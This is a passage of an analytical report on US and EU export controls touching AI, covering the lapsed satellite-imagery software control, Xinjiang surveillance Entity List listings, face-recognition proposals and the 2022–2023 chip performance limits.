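Officials probably learned of this program when a company, unsure about its product, asked the government to classify it. This is an inference, but a fairly good one. Squire Patton Boggs thought such a request was the likely route, and that the software had been EAR99 until then. Akin Gump says items generally enter the holding series that way, and the four criteria do read like the feature list of a single product. If this is what happened, the control began with a product that came to officials' attention, and they worked out the threat afterwards, if at all. The usual explanations for a choice of control,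 such as danger, ease of counting or lobbying, don't fully account for that.

### Three programs that fall outside

Because the control covered only software that met all four criteria, a developer could avoid it by leaving out any one of them. The table compares a program that clearly needed a licence with three hypothetical alternatives.

| Program | Interface for marking objects | Normalises scale, colour and rotation | Trains the network | Matches rotation | Licence under 0D521 |
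|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite search tool, as described above | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same tool, trained on rotated copies | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Same tool, run by typed commands | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Road-mapping tool for car makers | Yes | Scale and colour only | Yes | No | No |

The tool trained on rotated copies is the best example of how easily developers could avoid the control. Instead of turning all 72 aircraft to face north, the developer makes 36 copies of each, one for every heading, and trains the network on all 2,592 pictures. Engineers do this routinely and call it data augmentation. It increases the variation among the samples, so the tool does not meet the second criterion, which requires software to reduce that variation. The network learns to recognise an aircraft at any angle, and training takes only somewhat longer on an ordinary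 graphics card.

Removing the interface is even easier. The user can mark the aircraft in a separate, free annotation program and pass the results along as a file. BIS might have objected if one company had sold the two programs as a set, but it would have had a much weaker case against a customer who combined them.

The road-mapping tool in the table is the type of product that worried industry. A car fitted with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, records point clouds of streets, and BIS never defined "geospatial". Akin Gump asked whether the word could cover crop monitoring, rooftop security cameras or a phone video with location data. The optics society SPIE made a similar point in *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*, and noted that BIS had not defined "rotational normalization" or "rotational pattern" either.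 The mapping tool falls outside the rule even on the broadest reading, because street signs stand upright and the tool doesn't need to rotate them. But SPIE named two published network designs, RotEqNet and Harmonic Networks, that have the handling of rotation built in. A mapping company that adopted one of them would have had reason to seek legal advice on whether the rule applied.

A company could also get around the control without changing the program, by keeping the software at home, training a detector for a customer and exporting only the finished network. The network is the part that finds the missile launchers, but by itself it has no interface and trains nothing, so it would appear to fall outside the entry.

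Law firms welcomed the narrow wording. Export Compliance Daily reported in January 2020 that one firm saw it as a sign of a careful approach to AI, after industry had feared broad controls. The wording spared ordinary businesses, but it also meant that the control could hardly hold back a foreign military with a few competent programmers. SPIE cited evidence that countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement might already have better software. BIS withheld a convenient product, but the satellite images, labelled examples and method needed to make one were all available elsewhere or not covered.

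### How the control ended

A control that only one country applies mostly sends customers to suppliers elsewhere, so the control's effect depended largely on whether Wassenaar adopted it. The United States submitted its proposal in 2020, within the first year, as the rules required. BIS's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) extended the control to 6 January 2022 because the pandemic had kept the group from meeting. A year later, BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended it to 6 January 2023, on the grounds that limited deliberations in 2021 had left too little time for the proposal. BIS now called the software an "emerging technology" and described its own actions as consistent with Section 1758, which it had not used in 2020.

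The pandemic is only part of the explanation, because Wassenaar members still agreed on many other changes in December 2021. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2021) shows that they raised the limit for computers from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops. They also added software for designing chips with a new type of transistor, two semiconductor materials and a combustion technique for engines. BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) brought these four items into American law as emerging technologies. Members did not agree to control imagery software, perhaps because they doubted that they could, but their deliberations are confidential.

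The last realistic chance came at the meeting in Vienna on 30 November and 1 December 2022, the first full one since 2019. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), issued afterwards, has no entry for imagery software in its section on sensors and lasers, where one would expect it. *Dual Use Export Controls Updated*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg of the American entries that BIS changed as a result, does not mention such software either. Wassenaar also works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block proposals. SIPRI reports that Russia vetoed several additions to the list after the invasion of Ukraine, but whether this proposal was among them is not public.

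The control could last beyond three years only if the under secretary in charge of BIS determined that it served national security or foreign policy and published that decision. The amendment history in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, as of June 2026, lists nothing after the January 2022 extension, so the control almost certainly lapsed on 6 January 2023.

The lapse is easy to miss because the entry is still in the regulations, with the 2023 date beside it. BIS does not seem to remove expired entries from the table, which still lists an epoxy that hides electronic components from X-rays, with an expiry date of November 2016. Since the lapse, companies have been able to send the imagery software to most countries without a licence, unless the buyer is on the Entity List or the exporter knows of a forbidden use.

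## 2019 to 2024: surveillance and human rights

In October 2019, three months before it controlled satellite imagery software, BIS acted against the use of machine vision for surveillance in Xinjiang, in north-western China. The Chinese government was detaining very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims there, and police relied on cameras, checkpoints and databases to decide whom to stop. Until then, officials had mostly feared what a foreign military might do to other countries, but here a government was using the technology on its own population. It bought much of the equipment from companies that also sold cameras to shops and schools.

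A face-recognition system first finds the faces in an image. A neural network then turns each face into a list of numbers. The network is trained on labelled photographs to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person. The system compares each new list with those in a database and reports a match if one is close enough.

None of this takes much computing power. Suppose the network describes each face with 512 numbers of four bytes each, and the database covers all of Xinjiang's roughly 25 million people. It needs

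25 × 10^6 × 512 × 4 bytes ≈ 51 gigabytes,

which fits in the memory of one server. Comparing a new face with all the others takes about 1,000 operations per person, or 2.6 × 10^10 in total, and the same server can do that in under a second. Thousands of cameras need more machines, but a limit on the fastest chips would hardly affect them.

The seller matters at least as much as the item, because a police force would find it much harder to manage without the company that connects its cameras to identity records and keeps the system running.

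### The listing of October 2019

BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) took effect on 9 October and named 28 Chinese entities. Twenty were public bodies: Xinjiang's regional public security bureau, 18 local bureaus under it and a police college. The other eight were companies: Hikvision and Dahua, which make surveillance cameras; SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, known for face recognition; iFlytek, known for speech recognition; Meiya Pico, which sells tools for extracting data from phones and computers; and the lesser-known Yixin.

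BIS applied the same general test it had used for the supercomputer centres in 2015, but this time it cited only foreign policy interests. It accused the police bodies of acting against those interests and the companies of "enabling" such acts. It wrote that all 28 were implicated in abuses in China's "campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Muslim minorities. BIS did not explain what each company had supplied.

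The listing required a licence for every item subject to the BIS rules, with no exceptions and a presumption of denial for most goods. BIS promised to review applications case by case for a few goods, such as explosives detectors and protective equipment against chemical or biological agents. Hogan Lovells' *BIS targets alleged human rights violations by expanding Entity List* (2019) notes that these goods included surgical masks and disinfectant soap.

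Listings like these tend to last. The committee that decides on them, with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

### Hikvision and SenseTime after the listing

The listing restricted what the eight companies could buy but not what they could sell. Hikvision could still supply Chinese-made cameras to the police in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, as long as the cameras did not contain enough American technology to fall under the BIS rules. The listing also did not remove equipment that the police already had.

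The licence requirement also applied only to the named bodies. Hogan Lovells told clients that it did not automatically extend to legally distinct parents, subsidiaries or sister companies. An exporter still had to make sure that such a company was not acting as a front or agent for a listed one, which is difficult when the ownership is complicated.

Hikvision's revenue nearly doubled between 2018, the last full year before the listing, and 2025. It was about 50 billion yuan in 2018, and Hikvision (2026) reported 92.51 billion yuan ($12.95 billion) for 2025, with a net profit of 14.20 billion. Overseas revenue was 27.22 billion yuan, or 29 percent of the total. The overseas share was about the same in 2018, so overseas revenue also nearly doubled.

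Hikvision's revenue growth slowed from about 19 percent in 2018 to 0.01 percent in 2025, but the listing is only one possible cause. Chinese local governments, which are important customers, ran short of money. The United States also barred its federal agencies from buying Hikvision equipment and in 2022 stopped approving new models for the American market. Unlike an export control, those measures restrict what Hikvision can sell. Growth recovered in the first quarter of 2026, when revenue was 12 percent higher than a year earlier.

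SenseTime did less well. Its revenue rose only from about 3.0 billion yuan in 2019 to about 3.8 billion in 2024, it lost money every year, and it moved much of its business from city surveillance to generative AI. Here too, the listing was not the only pressure on the company, since the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it in 2021.

The difference may be partly due to what the two companies need to buy. A camera maker can get image sensors and modest processors from many suppliers outside the United States, whereas a company that trains large networks needs powerful graphics chips, and in 2019 Nvidia dominated that market. Even so, the listing seems not to have fully cut off access to American chips. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that iFlytek was renting time on Nvidia's A100 chips and that SenseTime had bought restricted parts through intermediaries. Unlike NUDT,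 which had developed a substitute for the American chip in its supercomputer, neither company had to develop its own.

Whether the listing failed depends on its aim. BIS wrote that it wanted to keep items under its rules from being used in activities contrary to American foreign policy. That goal is narrower than ending surveillance in Xinjiang, and the listing could achieve it, at least in part, while Hikvision prospered. Many people would accept a duty not to supply an abusive police force even if someone else will, and that duty is a moral reason for the control. It does not show that the control deprived the police of anything they could not replace. They probably had Chinese substitutes for cameras and face matching from the start.

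### The European rule for unlisted items

The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 on dual-use exports, which entered into force on 9 September 2021 according to European Sources Online, created a category of "cyber-surveillance items" and names no companies. The category covers dual-use products that their makers "specially designed" for watching people covertly. Such products work by gathering or examining the data in computer and telecommunication systems.

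The definition fits spyware and wiretapping best. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) trace the first controls on interception systems, introduced in 2012, to the Libyan regime's use of these systems. The EU's control list now includes devices that intercept mobile phone traffic, systems that analyse internet traffic on a national scale, and software for breaking into phones and computers.

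Article 5 of the regulation covers cyber-surveillance items that are not on the list but are or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If a national authority tells an exporter that a sale carries this risk, the exporter needs a licence, much as with an American is-informed letter. If the exporter learns through its own checks that a customer intends such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

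As with American end-use controls, much depends on what the exporter knows. Under the guidelines, an exporter is "aware" only if it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse, and knowing that misuse is possible is not enough. But exporters have to investigate, and the guidelines list warning signs, such as advertising that mentions covert surveillance or a buyer with close ties to a government known for repression. An exporter that wants the sale still has little reason to investigate thoroughly.

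Exporters waited three years for this advice. The Commission's recommendation containing it came out on 16 October 2024, as SIPRI notes.

Face recognition fits the European definition poorly. The guidelines treat it as a technology with many uses that does not automatically count as a cyber-surveillance item. Software that analyses stored video could count, but only if its developers designed it mainly for covert surveillance. Cameras that film people in public places do not count, because they do not take data from an information or telecommunication system, but a complete system of cameras and AI software might count.

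The word "covert" is the hardest to apply, because people in Xinjiang could see many of the cameras and knew about the checkpoints. Visible surveillance can intimidate people because they know about it. The Council allows that surveillance in a public place can count as covert if someone diverts the data to a purpose that the people filmed do not know about. A lawyer could use that passage to argue that Article 5 covers a Xinjiang-style system, but an exporter's lawyer could argue just as easily that everyone knew what the cameras were for.

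### The American proposal of 2024

By then, BIS had begun to look beyond named companies. In July 2020 it asked for comments on controlling face recognition, and that October it extended its human rights review to licence applications for items controlled on other grounds. It also cited surveillance as one of its reasons for the October 2022 chip rule. In December 2022 Congress extended BIS's power over Americans' work for foreign military intelligence to cover work for foreign security services.

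BIS published the fullest plan on 29 July 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It argued that face recognition combined with AI let governments track people on a scale that would once have taken thousands of hours of manual work. It proposed controls on both the buyer and the item.

The first control would require a licence to send any item on the control list to a "foreign-security end user" in a country that is under a US arms embargo, such as China, or that the United States embargoes unilaterally or treats as a sponsor of terrorism. The term meant bodies with authority to "arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force". It covered police at every level and private companies that do such work for them, and could include prisons, labour camps and genetic data centres. BIS excluded fire and ambulance services. It promised to review applications case by case and to presume denial where it saw an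 unacceptable risk of abuse.

This approach avoids a weakness of the 2019 listing, because a definition covers all of China's police forces, including any created later. BIS had added 103 names to the Entity List on human rights grounds by July 2024, but China has thousands of police forces. But exporters have to work out which customers fit the definition, and the control applies only if the exporter knows that the item is meant for one of them.

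BIS also proposed adding face-recognition systems and software to existing entries for police equipment, alongside lie detectors and fingerprint readers. BIS's explanation described systems designed for mass surveillance and scanning crowds, but the proposed entry was broader. It listed "facial recognition systems", with notes exempting systems that unlock phones, cars and buildings, and software that only detects a person without identifying anyone. An airport system that compares travellers with a watch list could therefore need a licence for export to some countries. BIS expected fewer than 200 licence applications a year from the whole proposal, so it can't have expected much effect on trade.

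The three controls would treat the same sale differently, as these invented examples show. The seller is American in the columns for US rules and European in the column for Article 5.

| Sale | 2019 listing | EU Article 5 | US proposal of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers for a listed Xinjiang police bureau | Licence, usually refused | Not covered | Licence if the servers are on the control list |
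| The same servers for an unlisted police force elsewhere in China | Not covered | Not covered | Licence if the servers are on the control list |
| Software that matches faces in stored video, for the unlisted force | Not covered | Possibly covered | Licence |
| Face unlocking for an unlisted phone maker | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

BIS had still not adopted the proposal two years later. In a letter of 25 August 2026 published by the Office of Senator Wyden (2026), six members of Congress from both parties asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to finish the rules. They wrote that American companies could still sell face-recognition systems for domestic surveillance to security agencies in countries of concern. That is true of agencies that are not on the Entity List, but the Xinjiang bureaus are still on it.

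The legislators wanted to go further than BIS had proposed. They asked for a licence requirement for business with security agencies outside a list of trusted countries, and for controls on systems that recognise people by their gait or heartbeat or sort them by race or sex. They also wanted foreign surveillance companies to swear to their American suppliers that they did not serve security agencies outside those countries.

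The face recognition proposal does not seem to be a priority at Commerce. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* summarises the department's 2026 agenda and includes the companion proposal on military and intelligence users, but not this one. The summary doesn't list it among the withdrawn rules either, so BIS may have stopped work on it without withdrawing it.

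### Subsidiaries and the spyware market

Critics of named lists often point to spyware, software that secretly takes over a phone. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) draws on Mythical Beasts, the think tank's study of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control spyware, but some countries never joined and others enforced the rules loosely. The study found that vendors set up subsidiaries abroad to get around restrictions in any one country. When export controls restricted QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, it used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. Founders and staff also tend to reappear at new companies.

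The think tank concludes that controls targeting only named companies and countries lag behind the market. It recommends that governments keep these controls but also track the companies' owners, resellers and key staff.

The evidence is strongest against controls that stop at a border. QuaDream was a seller escaping its own country's licensing rules, while Hikvision is a buyer on a foreign government's list. A spyware company can also move fairly easily because it consists mostly of programmers, whereas Hikvision has factories and a large sales network and cannot close and reopen under another name. The comparison still holds to the extent that Hikvision can have an unlisted subsidiary place an order.

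Defenders of lists can reply that naming a company harms it in ways a new subsidiary may not undo. After BIS listed NSO Group, Israel's best-known spyware maker, in November 2021, a planned sale to the American defence company L3Harris fell through in 2022. A list also puts exporters on notice. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how Cadence Design Systems sold chip-design tools to an alias of NUDT, the Chinese military university on the list since 2015. The alias worked for a while, but Cadence had ignored signs of who the buyer was. It pleaded guilty in 2025 and faced $140 million in penalties and forfeitures.

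BIS reported in the Federal Register that eleven of the 22 comments on its 2020 inquiry favoured controls on uses and buyers over controls on items. Exporters argued that surveillance technology is widespread, that a control on items would also restrict products such as keyless cars, and that its technical descriptions would soon be out of date. They had an interest in saying so, because losing a few customers costs less than getting licences for a whole product line, but they were probably right about cameras and servers.

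BIS tried to close the gap for subsidiaries. Its Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025 extended the Entity List to any company owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. For example, the rule covered a company owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another. A listed company could still avoid the ownership test by cutting its stake to 49 percent, and the test did not cover an unlisted parent or a sister company. But the rule would have ended the easiest form of evasion, buying through a wholly owned subsidiary.

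Less than two months later BIS suspended the rule for a year. Miller & Chevalier attribute this to trade negotiations between the United States and China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Nothing suggests that officials had come to think subsidiaries were harmless, so this is fairly good evidence that commercial interests can determine whether a control applies. The suspension also weakens the criticism that lists must always fall behind, because BIS had written a remedy for part of the problem and then chose to suspend it. BIS added no names to the Entity List in the first half of 2026.

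### Face recognition as a listed item

SIPRI suggested in 2026 that states add face recognition to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement or the EU, with technical parameters to help exporters decide whether the control covers their training data and models. A subsidiary cannot avoid such a control by changing its name, and if many countries adopt it, a customer cannot simply buy from a supplier in another country.

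Even the most obvious parameters, speed and database size, would be hard to use, because one server can hold the faces of a whole region and a developer could split a large database into several small ones. Accuracy would not distinguish a police system from one at an airport gate. Officials would probably have to rely on what the developers designed the system for, as the EU does now.

A shared list would also not bind China, the most important seller, because China does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Hikvision and Dahua could go on supplying police forces abroad whatever the members agreed. The list would keep European, Japanese and American companies out of that trade, and it might matter for the specialised software in which they still lead.

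## 2022 to 2023: chips as the common input to every military use

On 7 October 2022 BIS released a rule that addressed together most of the dangers it had acted against separately since 2015. BIS (2022) wrote that China was using advanced computers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions, improve autonomous military systems and track its own citizens. The rule's main measure was a licence requirement for exporting powerful AI chips to any buyer in China. BIS said it would presume denial for most applications.

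The military and police uses that BIS named have little in common apart from computing. One was "cognitive electronic warfare", in which software learns to recognise and jam unfamiliar radar signals. Engineers building such a system need radar recordings, weapons designers need physics programs, and police need cameras, but all of them can use the same chips.

BIS kept and strengthened its older lists. It extended the licence requirement for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List to many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. This mattered because factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. The 28 included NUDT, the supercomputing centres and four companies that BIS had listed over surveillance in Xinjiang (SenseTime, Megvii, Dahua and iFlytek), but not Hikvision.

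The rule also restricted equipment for making advanced chips in China. NUDT had replaced Intel's coprocessor with one of its own after 2015, and China could likewise replace banned chips if its factories could make substitutes. BIS later described its targets as "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed and nobody in China made.

### The letters to Nvidia and AMD

Two American companies had learned of the chip limits six weeks earlier. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia, according to a company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $400 million in sales. AMD, a smaller rival, also reported new restrictions (Fortune, 2022).

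These were is-informed letters, which BIS rarely used, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022). The firm says their legal basis was § 744.21, an end-use control aimed at military users and uses in a few countries. BIS applied it very broadly. Nvidia's statement, quoted in Security Systems News' *Sale of top AI chips to be halted with China*, shows that the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The government's reason was that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to" military purposes. A supplier therefore needed a licence to sell A100s to a Chinese online shop that wanted them for product recommendations, even if nobody suspected the shop of anything.

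The October rule made this private requirement public and applied it to all chip companies. BIS later defended how quickly it issued the rule, saying a six-month delay would have let Chinese customers stockpile parts for supercomputers.

### Why officials stopped sorting buyers

*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, offers an explanation for why controls moved from named buyers to a whole country. Since the 1990s, Kot writes, the United States had approved dual-use exports to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. That policy works only if officials can tell the two kinds of export apart. Kot calls this ability "distinguishability" and argues that it depends on the buyer's country as well as on the technology.

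The two features of a country that matter most in Kot's account are how far private companies must serve the state's aims and how closely civilian and military industries work together. The first matters because a government with enough power over a company can make it hand over technology. On the second, China under Xi Jinping has pursued "military-civil fusion", a policy of removing the barriers between the two industries. As companies' ties to the state and to the military grew stronger, harmless sales became harder to tell from dangerous ones, and Washington stopped trying to distinguish them.

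BIS gave much the same reason in the October rule, writing that military-civil fusion makes it harder to tell which items are for forbidden uses, and that this weakens controls that depend on what the exporter knows. Chips make the problem worse because the same data centre can be used to train a shopping assistant one week and a targeting system the next with no visible change, whereas it is at least clear who is using a camera in a police station.

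Some details of the rule fit this argument. BIS said it would review license applications for chip-making equipment case by case if the factory in China had owners from the United States or certain allied countries, and would presume denial if the owners were Chinese. It seems to have trusted owners whom Beijing could not easily command.

But poor distinguishability does not show how much computing power would be dangerous, or that the military was the only concern. Kot quotes an analyst who thought the economic costs to China were "well out of proportion" to the stated military worries, and saw the controls as an attempt to stop China from becoming an advanced economic equal. American officials denied this. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead, and the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible".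 When a company quoted these remarks in its comments on the rule, BIS replied that the controls were consistent with the policy Sullivan had described. A government that wants the largest possible lead has reason to restrict chips even where it can identify the civilian buyers. Kot also cautions that the thesis rests on a single case, so it can't separate the effect of distinguishability from that of a general fear of China.

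The other half of the reasoning was that chips were scarce in a way that algorithms and data were not. According to a Fubon Securities estimate in a 2022 article carried by CSET, Nvidia had nearly 95 percent of the market for AI chips in data centres and AMD had the rest. Both companies were American and depended on a few factories abroad, so BIS could regulate almost the entire supply.

### The chip limits of October 2022

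A chip needed a licence for export to China if both its computing speed and its data transfer rate reached set thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting ordinary memory.

The multiplication by bit length stops a seller from choosing a convenient number format. Nvidia's published figures for the A100 are 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The product is the same either way:

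312 × 16 = 624 × 8 = 4,992

The A100 is therefore just over the first limit. Its links to other Nvidia chips carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the second limit, so BIS evidently based the limits on this chip.

Officials cared about the links because a large model does not fit on one chip. Engineers divide the work of training it among hundreds or thousands of chips, which exchange intermediate results throughout. Slow links leave expensive chips idle until data arrives. A chip with slow links can still do well at jobs that fit on a few chips, such as running a small model, and BIS apparently wanted to allow sales for such uses.

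Within weeks of the new limits, Nvidia had the A800, an A100 with its links to other chips slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 the company did the same to the H100 and called it the H800. Neither chip needed a licence under the limits.

The A800's slower links could make little difference to training speed, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that in each training step a chip calculates for one second, then exchanges 60 gigabytes with its neighbours. The exchange takes 0.10 seconds on an A100 and 0.15 seconds on an A800, so the whole step takes 1.10 or 1.15 seconds, a difference of less than 5 percent. Engineers can reduce this difference by having the chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. The loss is larger for models that need more communication, but a Chinese laboratory could usually make up for it by buying a few more chips.

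### The limit for supercomputers

BIS added a separate end-use control for supercomputers, which it defined as systems that can reach 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS explained the volume as racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet on 6,400 square feet of floor, which works out to 400 racks. The size limit excludes computers scattered across a large site that reach the same speed only when added together.

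Exporters need a licence for a wide range of chips and computers if they know the items will go into such a machine in China. This includes chips far below the 4,800 limit, and no licence exception applies. BIS expected only five applications a year under this control, compared with 1,600 under the new chip entries, perhaps because few companies would apply for a licence that BIS had said it would refuse.

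This filled the gap that Tianhe-2 had exposed in 2015, although Tianhe-2, at 54.9 petaflops, would still have fallen below the limit, as would the upgraded Tianhe-2A, at 95. TaihuLight, at 125 petaflops, would have exceeded it. About 5,100 A100s also reach the limit, because each can do 19.5 teraflops on 64-bit numbers, and many companies that train AI models want at least that many A100s.

### The revision of October 2023

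A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap that Nvidia had used. BIS said it had learned that chips below the original limits could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The rule dropped the condition about links between chips, and CSET points out that Nvidia had designed its products for China around that condition. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the condition, but the new entry does not contain it, and BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* states that the rule removes it.

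BIS also gave the speed measure a name, total processing performance, and a clearer formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. These steps make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula has a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their values, and if the chip handles several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest total.

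The new wording removed an ambiguity. In 2022 BIS had defined bit length as that of the longest input or output of an operation. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits, so a strict reader could have rated the A100 at 312 × 32 = 9,984. Since 2023 only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied counts. Exporters must also ignore "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and lets manufacturers advertise double the speed.

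The A100 performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so the result is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as before. The H100 performs about 494.5 trillion, which gives 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit.

With the condition about links gone, manufacturers could have avoided a limit on TPP alone by selling several smaller chips in place of one large one. BIS therefore added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. For example, three hypothetical chips, each with a TPP of 1,700 and an area of 280 square millimetres, would have a combined TPP of 5,100. That is more than an A100, though each chip is far below the TPP limit of 4,800. But each has a density of 1,700 ÷ 280 = 6.1, above the new limit of 5.92, so it would need a licence.

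| Chip | TPP | Silicon area, mm² | Performance density | Links, GB per second | Licence for China, October 2022 | Licence for China, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |

A manufacturer can lower a chip's density by making the chip larger, but this is expensive. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors does not lower the density.

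The 2023 limits form tiers, and some chips need only a notice to BIS:

| Type of chip | Limits | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chip, upper tier | TPP of at least 4,800; or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 | Licence, usually refused |
| Data-centre chip, lower tier | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice; BIS decides within 25 days whether the sale needs a licence |
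| Chip for other uses, such as games | TPP of at least 4,800 | The same notice |
| Chip for other uses | TPP below 4,800 | None under this entry |

The exemption for consumer chips depends on how the manufacturer designs and markets them. Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, has a TPP of about 5,300, and the company released a slightly slower version for China with a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia also designed a data-centre chip, the H20, to fall just under the lower tier.

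BIS also extended the chip controls to more countries and to companies anywhere with a headquarters or parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. The difficulty was again in telling military from civilian use, which is no easier at a subsidiary in Singapore than at its parent in Shenzhen.

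In 2022 BIS described the threat from AI in general terms. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made large language models famous, it singled out "large dual-use AI foundation models" as particularly worrying because they could help to design weapons of mass destruction and plan operations. The new limits suit this concern because training such models takes thousands of fast chips.

Chip controls are less well matched to weapons themselves. One commenter told BIS that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips made in China. BIS conceded that some weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but insisted that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do. A missile seeker or jammer must run its software on a small, rugged, low-power processor, so a limit on data-centre chips affects it mainly while engineers are training that software.

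### How AI training and nuclear simulation rank the same chips

Nuclear simulation was still on BIS's list of reasons, but TPP is a poor guide to a chip's value for that work. Adjusted peak performance, the older measure for whole computers, ignores the low-precision arithmetic that AI relies on. Nvidia's chips handle numbers in groups of 32, too few to count as vector processors, so they should get the lower weight. For the A100 this gives

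0.3 × 19.5 = 5.9 weighted teraflops (WT).

The older rule's limit for computers at the time was 29 WT, and the same chip that was just over the AI limit reached about a fifth of that. BIS explained to a puzzled commenter that the two measures apply to different goods, since TPP rates a single chip and the older measure rates processors working together.

| Chip | 64-bit speed, teraflops | Older measure, WT | TPP |
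|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon Phi, as used in Tianhe-2 (2013) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 64 |
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 7.8 | 2.3 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 5.9 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 67 | 20.1 | 15,824 |
| Nvidia H800 (2023) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 15,824 |

The H800 is the exception because Nvidia slowed its 64-bit arithmetic as well as its links to other chips, probably to keep large clusters below the supercomputer limit. By the older measure, it is no faster than the coprocessor Intel sold for Tianhe-2 ten years earlier, but by TPP it is about 250 times as fast.

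The V100 is therefore the better choice for a weapons laboratory that cares only about 64-bit speed, since it is almost eight times as fast as the H800 at that work. An AI company would choose the H800, whose TPP is almost eight times as high. Exporting the H800 to China has required a licence since October 2023. The V100 has not required one under the same entry, because its TPP is below 2,400 and its density is only 2.5 (2,000 ÷ 815).

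BIS controls nuclear simulation mainly through the supercomputer rule and the Entity List. Under these, a V100 still needs a licence if the exporter knows it is going into a supercomputer or to a listed laboratory. Programmers can also combine many low-precision operations to get accurate 64-bit results, at least for some calculations, so AI chips are more useful for physics than they appear in the table. Even so, the chip limits mostly restrict AI training.

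### Chinese models on permitted chips

The best-known Chinese model of the period ran on chips that the 2022 rule had let through. The company DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the training took roughly

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

about a thirtieth of 10^26. The main part of it lasted less than two months.

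V3 is better evidence about the loophole than about whether the controls failed, although many people took it as proof that they had. DeepSeek used chips that were as fast as an H100 at calculation and that it could buy legally for much of 2023, and its engineers worked hard to get around the slower links. V3 does show that a company can make good use of a modest cluster, which weakens the assumption that only those with enormous numbers of chips matter.

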